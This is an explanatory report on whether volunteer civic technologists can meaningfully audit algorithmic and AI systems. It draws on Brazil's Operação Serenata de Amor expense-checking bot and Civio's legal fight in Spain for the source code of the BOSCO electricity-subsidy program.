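# Can volunteer civic technologists provide meaningful outside oversight of AI systems?

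## Civic technologists, outside audits and what counts as meaningful oversight

Civic technologists apply software, data or design skills to public problems, usually through a volunteer group or a small non-profit. They put government data into usable form, build websites that help residents find services, and sometimes check how public bodies and companies use software. This checking matters more now that welfare offices, courts and employers use automated systems to score people, and a few companies sell general-purpose AI widely. The organizations that run these systems know far more about them than the people affected by them do. It is an open question whether outsiders, many of them unpaid, can learn enough to hold those organizations to account.

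"AI" is a loose term in this field. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of who examines these systems and with what effect, applies it to any deployed product with a significant algorithmic or data-driven component, from criminal risk scores to large language models. A ministry's fixed eligibility rules and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) pose very different problems for outsiders, but the same sort of people have often examined both kinds of system, using similar methods.

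### Where civic technology came from and where it stands

In the United States the best-known volunteer network grew out of Code for America, a non-profit that works to improve government services. Volunteers met regularly in local chapters called "brigades", built apps for their own cities and pressed officials to release data. Code for America's *Reflections on the Brigade Network's Next Chapter* dates the brigades to 2012. *Code for America Brigades*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory, records 25,000 members in 85 chapters.

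This volunteer network depended on paid staff. According to StateScoop's *Cut loose, Code for America’s former local brigades look to regroup*, the brigade programme had 14 full-time employees and a budget of more than $3 million as recently as 2022. Code for America also gave the chapters fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity handles the money and legal paperwork for groups too small to do it themselves. In February 2023 it told the roughly 60 remaining chapters that the sponsorship would end. Its chief executive, Amanda Renteria, had explained in an internal memo that volunteering was down, that governments and volunteers were increasingly worried about privacy and security, and that short projects often had no lasting effect without a continuing partnership. Code for America carried on as a professional organisation and, by its own count, worked in 27 states in 2025.

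Some of the brigades regrouped as the Alliance of Civic Technologists. Groups from 16 cities took part in its launch in 2023, but Eder (2024), in *Chi Hack Night joins the Alliance of Civic Technologists*, lists only seven founding members, each with two delegates. Christopher Whitaker, one of the organisers, told StateScoop that the alliance would support the network and build no products itself.

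Taiwan's g0v (pronounced "gov-zero") has never had a parent organisation of that kind. It began in 2012 with a call to "fork the government", a programmer's term for copying a project and developing the copy separately. About every two months, volunteers hold a hackathon, a day of joint work on projects that participants propose. The 73rd took place in May 2026. g0v invites designers, lawyers, journalists and government officials as well as coders. Participants publish their results under open licences, so others can continue a project if its founder loses interest. The community's relations with the state are fairly close. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Multinational Civic Tech Event, Facing the Ocean, Concludes* describes a three-day event that g0v ran with its Japanese and Korean counterparts, where civil servants from all three countries worked alongside more than a hundred other participants.

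Elsewhere, funding is the recurring problem. Sanders and Schneier, in *Rewiring Democracy*, report that Open Knowledge Brasil, a pioneer of the field, has shrunk from 15 staff to 8, all part-time, and they call a huge fraction of the civic-technology landscape "a graveyard". TechCabal Insights' *Nigeria's Civic Tech Funding Crisis* (2025) recounts that many Nigerian groups relied almost entirely on foreign grants when the US government froze its funding in January 2025. By contrast, National Civic League's *Curating the Curators* (2026) notes a wave of civic apps that people wrote with AI coding tools in the first months of 2026. Sanders and Schneier expect such tools to let fewer and less specialised developers maintain a complicated project, but not to replace the lost income.

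### Volunteers, non-profits, journalists and academics

Very little of this history concerns audits. Brigades mostly built things, and much of the checking credited to "civic tech" is paid work that foundations and other donors support. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Auditing* lists 24 projects, including professional non-profits such as Humane Intelligence and the Eticas Foundation, a tracker that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) runs with help from the public, and a safety working group that includes industry leaders. Asking what volunteers can do requires distinguishing them from three other kinds of outsider.

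Volunteers work evenings and weekends without pay, choose their own targets and may stop at any time. Small professional non-profits have a few salaried staff, so they can spend two years on a records dispute or take an agency to court. Data journalists have a newsroom's salary, audience and legal department. Academics also have salaries, as well as students and statistical training, but their careers benefit more from publication than from reform.

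The results of outside audits vary with who conducts them. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with work from six other settings, including journalism, civil society and consulting. Journalists' audits had the most impact. Civil-society groups often won change through legal action. The ACLU, for instance, obtained an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. Academics were technically strong but seldom attached demands to their findings, and the word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of their studies of specific products, models and algorithms. The survey has no separate category for unpaid volunteers. The track record of outside auditing is therefore largely that of people who do it for a living, and it is not evidence of what volunteers achieve.

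In practice, volunteer and paid work overlap. A volunteer project may hire its founder, or a professor's students may do the testing for course credit. The Markup, a newsroom, built its Citizen Browser project on data donation, in which many people give investigators their own records or screen data to pool and study. Payment matters even in these mixed cases, because it usually determines who will still be working on the project in its third year.

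### What an audit is

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. This definition excludes, for example, a study of bias in a hypothetical algorithm, which has no target, and a general complaint about a chatbot, which has no stated expectation.

The usual classification of audits, set out in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), is based on who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone it hires, examines the product, as when a city tests software it is buying. In a third-party audit, an independent body specifically takes on the job, typically under standards set in advance.

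Definitions of the third category vary. Raji and colleagues include the 2018 human-rights assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, which Facebook itself engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to carry out. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer, which would rule that assessment out. Raji and colleagues also observe that the work of non-profits, journalists and academics is not conventionally counted as auditing, although they uncovered many of the best-known failures. Here, "outside audit" means a structured test of a system by people who neither built it nor take employment or payment from its operator.

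A company that pays for an audit can control what it covers. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned a consultancy called ORCAA to audit its tools and set the scope itself. Birhane and colleagues recount that critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the analysis, and that the company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after an advocacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Outsiders avoid that kind of control, but they usually lack inside access.

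### How much an outsider can see

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Anyone with an account has this kind of access to a public chatbot. Inside access means access to non-public material: code, training data, logs, documents, staff, or the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide inside access into grey-box, white-box and what they call outside-the-box access. A hypothetical program that scores welfare claimants for risk of fraud illustrates the differences.

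| Access | What the tester has | What a test might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome records only | Past decisions and how they turned out | Innocent women face investigation more often than innocent men |
| Black-box | Invented claimants in, scores out | A change of postcode alone raises the score |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as exact probabilities | Two claimants with the label "low risk" stand at 2% and 49% |
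| White-box | The model itself, with freedom to run and alter it | A variable that stands in for ethnicity drives the score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal tests | The agency trained the model on old investigations from a few poor districts |

The first row is not in the scheme of Casper and colleagues, but outsiders who study governments are often in that position. They cannot submit test inputs to a welfare agency's fraud-scoring system. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a guide for investigators, includes this situation under "black box" and gives an example from Sweden, where the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained outcome data from the social insurance agency. Such a test needs the system's decisions for each demographic group, with a record of whether they were correct, and a comparison group, such as people the agency picked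 at random. In France, the same newsroom got the source code of a welfare risk score. Its reporters rebuilt the system, ran public demographic data through it and made up profiles of typical claimants to see who fared worst. In Rotterdam, they even obtained the trained model and its data, which is very rare.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it gives testers evidence about the actual system and lets them repeat queries as often as needed. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

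### Freedom-of-information requests

Outsiders get internal records from public bodies mainly through freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands that a public body release records it holds. In the United States, federal agencies must disclose records on written request, and a requester can enforce this in court, according to HHS, the federal health department. ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, lists nine grounds for withholding records, and three of them bear heavily on software. The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information covers much of what private vendors supply, the one for classified defence and foreign-relations material covers security systems, and the one for personal privacy covers the individual records used to train a model. Governments in many countries also justify withholding by arguing that people who understood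 a fraud detector would learn to evade it.

Information requests can take much longer than their statutory deadlines, which are often under a month. Amnesty International warns of exchanges that last months or years and advises investigators to ask widely; Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 requests in the early stages of one series on welfare algorithms. Persistence can produce useful information even when agencies refuse most requests. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions refused many of more than 50 requests about its use of data analytics, but the replies it did give gradually let researchers describe several of its systems.

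These laws generally do not cover private companies. An investigator may ask an AI developer for its internal test results, but the developer may decline or not answer. Tender documents and contracts show some of what companies sell to governments. In some countries, data-protection law lets individuals demand the data an organisation holds about them, which is one route to data donation. Neither gives outsiders a right to inspect a company's model.

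### Four questions for any outside effort

Whether an outside effort amounts to meaningful oversight depends on whether the outsiders detected a real problem, proved it well enough to survive rebuttal, and caused a change, and whether they or somebody else kept watching afterwards. Access and independence are means to these ends. The same criteria apply to volunteers checking expense claims and to specialists checking an AI company.

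Detection comes first because official checks miss problems. The US standards agency NIST tested facial-recognition products regularly for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit, Gender Shades, with exposing the omission. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. A problem counts as real here if the system harms people, breaks a rule or fails to do what its operator claims, but an odd output that nobody can reproduce does not count.

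Outsiders have a harder time proving a finding than insiders do, because the operator holds the data that would confirm or refute it. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box results depend on which inputs the testers happened to choose, and a company will raise that objection. A finding can stand without the operator's agreement, but critics need enough of the method and data to rerun the test, and the central claim has to hold up when they do.

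As evidence of change, Birhane and colleagues look for redesigns, recalls, fines, bans and new rules, and find that only some audits lead to them. They also count press coverage as impact, which is reasonable for a survey but too broad for a test of oversight. Coverage can embarrass an operator into acting, and sometimes outsiders have no other way to apply pressure. But a company can wait for the attention to pass, and coverage alone doesn't help the person who lost a benefit or a job offer. A company can even use a critic's work as advertising. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, announced that it was "100% accurate" by the ACLU's own methodology, a claim that did not address the legal challenges over where it got its photographs. The test should therefore require a decision by the operator, a regulator, a legislature or a court that changes the system or its use. It should also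 require some evidence that the outsiders' work brought about the decision, since companies also change products for other reasons.

Oversight has to continue after a problem is fixed, because software changes and an operator can quietly undo the repair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that a conclusion about a frontier system may become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. It proposes periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest. Deep reviews require inside access and experts who can commit months to the work. Automated checks on a public product require much less access and time, and a volunteer group could plausibly run them if someone pays for the queries and fixes the script when it breaks.

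## Brazil: volunteers check politicians' expense claims

Operação Serenata de Amor (Operation Love Serenade) was almost entirely volunteer work. In 2016 a group of Brazilian programmers wrote software to search the expense claims of members of Congress for improper spending, and invited anyone interested to help. The volunteers were auditing government data that was already online, and they knew the expense rules from the start. Someone auditing a government algorithm, such as a welfare agency's risk score, usually has to fight for the records first and then work out what rules the software follows.

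Open Knowledge Brasil, which later took over the project, credits the main ideas to Irio Musskopf, a data scientist. Musskopf and two friends spent about five months gathering data and testing the idea with potential users. They opened a crowdfunding campaign in September 2016, just after the Senate removed President Dilma Rousseff from office. At the time, 352 of the 594 members of Congress were under investigation or facing charges for corruption or other serious crimes. The project's name comes from a popular Brazilian chocolate and alludes to a Swedish expenses scandal of the 1990s that involved a Toblerone bar.

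The campaign raised R$80,424 (about $24,700) from 1,286 people, according to Odilla and Mattoni's *Unveiling the layers of data activism*. This paid a core team of eight, including the founders, for three months, so the software was partly paid work. Some volunteers asked why certain contributors were paid and how the founders had chosen them. Odilla and Mattoni count 102 people who contributed on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Rights CoLab's *Operação Serenata de Amor* credits the project with more than 600 volunteers, but that is roughly the number who joined its group on the messaging app Telegram. Core team members recalled that very few people in the group helped, and that those who did usually wrote code for a couple of days and then disappeared.

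### How the program picked out a claim

Members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, can claim back meals, flights, fuel, car hire and similar costs from a monthly allowance. In 2021 the allowance ranged from R$30,788 to R$45,612, depending on the member's home state. *Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019), an article by two of the project's members, reports that officials processed more than 20,000 claims a month, largely by hand. The Chamber publishes the sums and the receipts, and the tax authorities publish the ownership, address and line of business of the companies that issued the receipts.

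Anyone could therefore check a claim, and volunteers in an older group, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), had been doing so since 2013. They looked up suppliers in the tax records, and some volunteers visited the listed addresses with a camera to see whether a company existed. Serenata's founders wanted to automate the search for suspicious claims.

Serenata de Amor's *How it works*, a guide to the code, describes how the program, Rosie, checked claims. Rosie downloaded the reimbursement records, one file per year from 2009 onwards, and a dataset of companies. It merged the two so that each claim included details of the business behind the receipt, and put dates, column names and document types into a uniform format. Then it ran a series of tests on every claim.

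The programmers had written these tests by turning the reimbursement rules into code. The allowance covers only the member's own meals, for example, and excludes alcohol. Rosie could also flag a restaurant bill from the member's home state if the member had been voting in Brasília at the time, and it flagged payments to companies with an inactive tax registration. Open Knowledge Brasil's *Rosie, the robot* explains that the program listed the reasons for each flag. Odilla and Mattoni describe the result as an estimated "probability of corruption", which is too strong. A receipt may show that a claim broke a rule, but it can't show whether the member meant to cheat or an assistant filled in the form wrongly.

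The flags appeared on a public website called Jarbas, where anyone could look up a member's expenses and read the details of each suspicion. In the early months, volunteers reviewed flagged claims themselves. If a claim still looked wrong, they used Brazil's Access to Information Law to ask the Chamber to account for the payment.

One deputy claimed R$727 (about $220) for 13 meals on the same day. The meals averaged about R$56, so a clerk checking only prices would have had little reason to object. But 13 meals in one day is hard to reconcile with a rule that pays only for the member's own food. The deputy returned the R$727, according to a 2016 news report that Odilla and Veloso (2024) cite in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*.

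### What came of the complaints

By January 2017 Rosie had flagged thousands of claims. The total it had scanned is uncertain, but at 20,000 a month the records from 2009 to the end of 2016 would come to nearly two million. Over five days that January the group checked flagged claims one by one and filed 587 information requests, questioning 971 reimbursements. The understaffed office that handled the allowance could not keep up. Odilla and Veloso report that the Chamber resorted to standard replies telling the group to contact the politicians directly, and that only 62 answers arrived, which leaves about nine in ten requests unanswered. Sanders and Schneier put the share without a response somewhat lower, at 80%.

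Pogrebinschi (2017), in *Operation "Love Serenade"*, an entry in a database of Latin American democratic experiments, gives slightly later figures. By March 2017 there had been 629 complaints, worth R$378,000 in total, and five cases had ended in an order to return money. The average complaint was about R$600, which turned out to be a serious weakness. When the group took its findings to prosecutors and to the Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending, it learned that a case had to involve a loss of at least R$10,000, or in some circumstances R$76,000, to justify the cost of an official procedure. The group protested that this informally allowed members of Congress to steal small amounts. A minimum is defensible for any single case, since an investigation can easily cost more than R$600, but it leaves nobody responsible for a large number of small abuses.

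Another explanation for the lack of prosecutions, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, is that Rosie's evidence was often too weak for prosecutors to open a case. Both explanations may be right. The minimum would have ruled out the 13 meals even with strong evidence, and a larger claim would still have needed more proof than a flag.

It is unclear how often Rosie was wrong. Odilla and Veloso give no count of mistaken flags and no total for the money returned, and the available numbers don't allow a good estimate of either. Unanswered requests leave claims unresolved, and the gap between thousands of flags and 971 questioned reimbursements doesn't measure error, because the volunteers may have run out of time. Of the four things that make oversight meaningful, the project clearly managed detection, but it proved only a small number of its cases.

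After the official route failed, one of the founders set up an automated Twitter account for Rosie. This broke the group's own rule against publishing names before the authorities had dealt with its requests, and other members criticised him for it. Each tweet named a politician, linked to the claim on Jarbas and asked readers to help check it. Public embarrassment worked better than hundreds of formal requests had, with some politicians responding at once and some paying money back.

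The Twitter account was also more likely to harm someone innocent. Sanders and Schneier describe a process in which a person audits each suspicious charge before anyone reports it, which matches the complaints of January 2017. According to Odilla and Veloso, the Twitter account named the politician first and then asked people to check the claim. A false positive could therefore cast suspicion on an honest politician in front of almost 40,000 followers. The group took legal advice to avoid defamation charges, and some early members kept their passports at hand in case they had to leave the country.

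The effect wore off. Twitter blocked the account for automatically tagging politicians, and when the team removed the tags, fewer people engaged with the posts. Over the years, politicians mostly stopped replying.

OPS, the older and less automated group, seems to have achieved more. By its own calculation, politicians have repaid R$6.22 million after its audits, and one of those it exposed went to jail. Its founder first reported a single senator to the Court of Accounts. An official there warned him that single cases were likely to be shelved and advised him to file several at once, so OPS reported 20 members of Congress. The same official knew a journalist, and the findings ran on a popular Sunday-night television programme. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Serenata, since OPS started three years earlier and also examines state and local politicians. Still, OPS benefited considerably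 from a helpful insider and a large television audience, neither of which depended on scanning claims faster.

### Why the project fell dormant

The founders had hoped to make a living from Serenata. One of them told Odilla and Mattoni that he had wanted "to have millions every year, to have 100 people working on it". The project's income never came close to that, and in February 2018 it moved into Open Knowledge Brasil, the national chapter of an international open-data organisation. Open Knowledge Brasil provided administrative and legal help but only about $1,400. One founder stayed for a year to run a data-science programme there. Within about four years of the launch, everyone in the original core group had left, most of them because, they said, they had bills to pay.

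Serenata also asked supporters for R$4,500 a month, enough to pay one person a modest salary for upkeep. Regular donations can support this kind of work for longer, as they do at Civio, a Spanish non-profit, but in July 2021 Serenata's 155 donors were covering only 62% of the amount it had asked for.

The project found programmers easily but had difficulty keeping them. Another founder pointed out that GitHub records every contribution, and that employers look at the record when they hire. A volunteer could add a useful line to a CV in a weekend and had little professional reason to come back to fix bugs. Others wanted to do more but did not know the code's language, Python, or found that the main tools were already finished. For a time the core team also insisted on English in the code and discussions, which some participants thought discouraged Brazilians.

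Although Rosie was known as a robot, it needed people to run and maintain it. According to Open Knowledge Brasil, someone ran the program by hand about once a month. In March 2021 it stopped working, and Jarbas stopped updating. Open Knowledge Brasil appealed for help, but the only volunteer who came forward was soon invited to work on other projects instead. Getting the tools running again took five months, although the only fault was a lack of computer memory.

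Rosie last tweeted on 10 November 2022. One follower suspected Twitter's new charges for automated accounts, but nobody has confirmed the cause. When Odilla and Veloso asked, Open Knowledge Brasil promised to investigate. Changes in data formats, even a renamed column in a government file, can also break a program like Rosie, but they play no part in either of the breakdowns that Odilla and her co-authors describe. Money and attention had run short well before the tweets stopped, and from 2020 Open Knowledge Brasil no longer treated Rosie as a priority.

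Sanders and Schneier found that by spring 2026 the code had gone about six years without a substantive update and Jarbas was offline. The developers call the project dormant. Yet Civic Tech Field Guide's *Rosie*, a directory entry last modified in September 2024, almost two years after the final tweet, listed the project as "Active". Counts of civic-technology projects that rely on such entries probably overstate how many projects are still monitoring anything. In principle anyone could revive Rosie, because the code is under an open licence and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Serenata de Amor* page offers it for reuse. But Ecosyste.ms' *okfn-brasil / serenata-de-amor issue stats*, which track activity on GitHub, show a full year in which nobody proposed a change to it.

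The idea behind Serenata has lasted better than its software. Sanders and Schneier trace the idea's influence in many later watchdog tools, including a financial-transparency app from the Japanese political party Team Mirai. In Brazil, some of Serenata's developers later built Perfil Político, which compiled public profiles of election candidates but has also had no updates since 2022.

The most substantial successor is Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"), which Open Knowledge Brasil launched as a platform in 2021. It collects the official gazettes in which municipalities publish contracts, appointments and other decisions, and makes them searchable. Journalists at The Intercept used it after the 2024 floods in Rio Grande do Sul, which killed at least 160 people. They found that the chief inspector of a flood-protection contractor's work had later joined that contractor's leadership. An official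 investigation later attributed the flooding to natural causes, but also noted failures in the floodgates, pumps and dikes.

Querido Diário takes more work to maintain than Rosie did. Rosie drew mainly on one well-organised source, but Querido Diário needs a separate small program for each city's website, and Brazil has 5,570 municipalities. Python Blumenau's *Querido Diário* (2020), a talk to local programmers, counted 303 of these programs. By 2026 the platform covered 469 municipalities, home to about a third of the country's population. A partner project, Diários do Clima ("Climate Diaries"), which helps journalists follow local environmental decisions, now sells subscriptions.

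## Spain: Civio and the electricity subsidy program BOSCO

Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, turned published rules into code much as the Serenata volunteers had, but used that code to check a government program instead of politicians. The program, BOSCO, determines whether a household gets a discount on its electricity bill. Civio found errors in BOSCO within about a year, without reading its code. A court did not order the code's release until September 2025, almost seven years after Civio first asked for it.

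### A discount that most eligible people did not get

Spain created the discount, called the *bono social*, in 2009 for about five million poor households. Electricity companies challenged it in court, and after a 2016 ruling the government tightened the rules and required existing recipients to register again by the end of 2018. *Spain*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, puts the number approved by then at close to 1.5 million. The old scheme had covered 2.4 million people, and an estimated 4.5 million met the new criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports a wider gap, with 1.1 million recipients out of a possible 5.5 million. For someone earning less than €470 a month, the discount was worth €137 a year.

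BOSCO can explain only part of the low take-up. AlgorithmWatch counts just over half a million refusals, against three million eligible people without the discount. Even if every refusal had been a mistake, refusals would account for roughly a sixth of the gap. Most of the others apparently never applied. AlgorithmWatch suggests that the paperwork put some people off and that others had not heard of the scheme. The discount is also open only to customers on a regulated tariff, according to the *Preguntas frecuentes* (FAQ) of MITECO, the ministry responsible. Low take-up was a good reason to examine the program, but not evidence that it was faulty.

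Applicants deal with an electricity supplier, not the ministry. The supplier enters the details of the applicant and the household, and BOSCO checks them against government records, including tax and social-security data, then shows the supplier a green or red flag. *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended Civio's case, found that suppliers merely pass this result on and have to follow it. A red flag comes with a reason only if the program could not complete the check. There is a sensible motive for keeping the reasons from the supplier, which has no need to know a customer's income or whether she has suffered domestic violence, but the applicant does not learn them either.

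BOSCO applies fixed legal rules and uses no machine learning. Applicants can qualify through low household income, with a higher limit for some households, such as those with a disabled member or a single parent. Some groups, such as large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement pension, qualify whatever their income. BOSCO is much easier to audit than a statistical risk score because anyone with the regulation and a household's details can work out whether the household qualifies.

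### Finding errors without the code

Civio's work on BOSCO began as reporting rather than as an audit. Its co-director David Cabo, a software developer, describes how it started in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with David Cabo from Civio*. The newsroom was covering the new rules in 2018, found the forms hard to understand, and built an online assistant so that people could check whether they qualified and download a completed form. The competition regulator announced the tool as a joint project with Civio (CNMC, 2018). By mid-2019 the assistant had helped more than 300,000 people, by Civio's count.

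To give correct answers, the assistant had to contain the same rules as BOSCO, so Civio had written a second version of the government's program. An auditor can check a program this way by writing another from the published rules, running the same case through both, and investigating whenever the answers differ. A difference does not show which program is wrong. The auditor may have misread the regulation, or the applicant may have given different details each time. The regulation may also be ambiguous, and Cabo recalls that parts of this one were not well specified.

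Civio could not test BOSCO with its own cases, because only suppliers could enter applications and the program relied on real people's records. Instead, some of Civio's users reported official results that differed from Civio's, and dozens of people called to say they believed BOSCO had wrongly refused them. The calls were a useful warning, but they could not show how often BOSCO made mistakes, because people it had wrongly approved had no reason to call and a few dozen complaints cannot establish an error rate for half a million refusals.

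Better evidence came from two documents the ministry released in 2019, after Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. The first was the functional specification, which sets out what the program should do at each step. The second was a set of test cases, each describing an applicant's situation and the answer the program should return. Civio compared them with the regulation and found that some of the expected answers were wrong, so BOSCO could pass its own tests and still refuse people who qualified.

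AlgorithmWatch describes one such applicant, a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. Suppose her income is slightly over the limit. She fails the income test, but she may still qualify because of her status. The regulation requires only one of the two conditions, so a correct program would then check her status. BOSCO rejected her automatically after the income test. Most applications would not expose this mistake, because it only affects people who have too much income but the right status. If the widow's income had been under the limit, both the regulation and BOSCO would have approved her, and if she had had too much income and no qualifying status, both would have refused her.

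It is less clear which status should have qualified her for the subsidy. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an analysis by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), attributes her eligibility to her being both retired and widowed. Her retirement pension is the more likely basis, since widowhood alone probably did not count. The rules that the Supreme Court summarises cover minimum pensions for retirement and permanent disability, and La Marea (2018) quotes Civio's complaint that the new criteria had excluded widows.

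Civio reported a second error, in which the program required large families to give a form of consent that the regulation did not require. No court has confirmed either error. The judge who first heard the case thought the two documents showed a working system and called the allegation unfounded. The Supreme Court recorded the errors as Civio's claims and did not rule on them. Civio has published both documents with the rest of the case file, so others can check its claims.

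Civio also says it worked with officials to correct some of the problems. If so, it helped bring about a real change years before any court helped. Civio doesn't say how many people got their discount back as a result.

In 2025 the newsroom applied the same approach to the Table of Risk Variables, a scoring method that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 in decisions on temporary leave. It built a simulator of the table and analysed 250 court decisions to see how the method works in practice.

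### What the running code would add

Cabo divides the making of BOSCO into two stages. Officials first turned the law into a technical specification, and programmers then turned the specification into a running system. The released documents let Civio check only the first stage.

Civio asked for the code of the version then in use because programming errors may not show up in the specification or test results. For example, if the specification correctly approves anyone whose income is at or below the limit but a programmer types "below", everyone exactly at the limit gets a red flag, and the specification will not show why. A program might also compare a monthly income with an annual limit in one rarely used branch, or treat a missing tax record as a failed test. Test results might reveal such errors, but only in situations that somebody thought to test, and programmers may change the software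 after the tests.

The state's lawyers replied that nobody needed the code, because a refused applicant could go to the consumer authorities and then to court to show that she met the legal requirements. This is a fair point for a single applicant, who wants the discount and does not need to know which line of the program was wrong. But this remedy helps only people who complain, and an applicant who does not know why she was refused may not realise that she has a case. The Supreme Court added that a mistake in an automated system affects everyone in the same position.

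Even the source code would not reveal an error in the tax records that BOSCO consults. Cabo also points out that BOSCO is an easy case, and that for a machine learning system, outsiders might need the training data or the model's weights, which journalists did obtain in Rotterdam.

### From the first request to the Supreme Court

Civio filed its request through the government's transparency website. The Supreme Court's account of the proceedings gives these dates:

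| Date | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2018 | Ministry | No reply to the request of 17 September, which counts as a refusal |
| 18 February 2019 | Transparency council | Ministry must release the specification, test results and related documents, but not the code |
| 30 December 2021 | Central administrative court | Code stays secret |
| 30 April 2024 | National Court | Code stays secret, and Civio must pay the costs of the appeal |
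| 11 September 2025 | Supreme Court | Ministry must give Civio the code |

The state's first main argument was that it owned the copyright in BOSCO and that someone who obtained the code could copy the program without a licence. Civio initially answered that BOSCO had no copyright. Spanish law excludes legal rules and official decisions from copyright, and in Civio's view a program that decides who receives a benefit is a legal rule written in code.

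The Supreme Court rejected this theory and treated BOSCO as an ordinary computer program with ordinary copyright, which Civio conceded at the hearing in July 2025. Civio won on a narrower point. Under Spain's transparency law, an exemption applies only if the harm from disclosure outweighs the public interest in it, and the judges found little harm here. Copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, but the state had written BOSCO itself to carry out a public duty and was not trying to sell it. The judges also suggested ways to reduce any remaining risk, such as a signed promise to use the code only for checking or a duty to keep it confidential.

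The security argument was harder for Civio to answer because the state had expert evidence. An official in charge of the ministry's information systems testified in a report that attackers who read the code could find unknown weaknesses and exploit them before anyone noticed. They might then reach connected databases, which held tax data and records of disability or gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) mentions another danger from the same report, that intruders would use government computers to mine cryptocurrency. A second report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, concluded that publishing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more severe.

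The Supreme Court could not reopen these factual findings, but it drew a different conclusion from them. It reasoned that if disclosure makes every program riskier, accepting that risk as sufficient reason to withhold code would exempt all government software from the transparency law, which the legislature had not intended. The lower courts should have weighed the risk against the public interest but had not. The judges noted that the code contained no personal data and that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. They also thought that outside scrutiny could improve security, since officials who expect it take more care and independent readers find weaknesses early.

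The last part of that reasoning is optimistic. Outsiders find weaknesses only if competent people examine the code, and a program for electricity discounts may not attract many of them. But the judges' main point does not depend on that part. A government that wants to withhold code now has to identify a specific danger in the program at issue.

Both lower courts had also accepted that BOSCO was merely a tool, and that the law determined who received the discount. The Supreme Court found that, in practice, no official took part in the decision once the supplier had entered the data. It cited a November 2024 finding by Spain's data-protection agency that BOSCO makes automated individual decisions under European law. It also gave weight to the fact that no independent authority checks such programs, so outside scrutiny depends heavily on access to the code. An explanation of how BOSCO was supposed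 to work was therefore not enough.

### Who can use the ruling

The judges recognised that Civio performs the function of a "social watchdog", a concept from the European Court of Human Rights. In a 2016 case against Hungary, that court set conditions for a right to official information, including one about the requester's role. Journalists meet that condition, and non-profits, academic researchers and bloggers can too. Spanish law goes further and gives everyone a right of access, so a group of volunteers could have sent the same request as Civio. Requesters don't have to give reasons, although a good reason helps when a court weighs the interests on each side.

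*El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025), a law journal article, treats the judgment as consolidating algorithmic transparency in Spain. But the judges were careful about its scope. They held that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, and they relied on the fact that BOSCO affects a social right of vulnerable people. Anyone who requests the source code of a different program will have to argue the balance between transparency and competing interests again, and may have a weaker case if that program, say, schedules road repairs.

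The order also gives the code to Civio, not to the public. It imposes no conditions, but the ministry could try to attach the confidentiality terms that the judges mentioned. Civio could then look for errors but not show others the lines that contain them, so outsiders would have to trust its findings. German officials have used similar restrictions. AlgorithmWatch reports that one person who asked for the code of a government auditing tool had to travel to the German ministry and read it on a screen.

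The judgment is not binding outside Spain. FSFE recounts that Jos van den Oever, one of its Dutch volunteers, asked the parliament in The Hague for the code of an app that shows its debates, went to court, and lost. The two results do not really conflict, because an app for watching debates matters far less than one that allots a subsidy, but a volunteer in the Netherlands currently has much less legal support for requesting code.

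### Waiting for the code

The ministry had not delivered the code by the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment. Civio was still waiting when it wrote its management report in early 2026, and it made enforcing the ruling a priority for the year. Its page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, reported no delivery in August 2026. At the end of that month, the latest BOSCO item on its English-language news page was from November 2025. Civio had pursued the code for eight years and would surely have announced its arrival, so the ministry had very probably still not complied almost a year after losing. Until it does, nobody outside the government can tell whether the second half of BOSCO's development introduced further errors.

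Such delays are common in Spain. Civio reviewed decisions by transparency authorities from 2015 to March 2025 and found that the central government had ignored 324 of them, and regional and local bodies 942. It blames the lack of any penalty for ignoring them, but acknowledges that the cause is sometimes administrative routine rather than a wish to hide something, which may also be true of BOSCO. In a separate dispute, Civio asked all 22 ministries for the names of their advisers, and after more than a year only four had supplied a full list.

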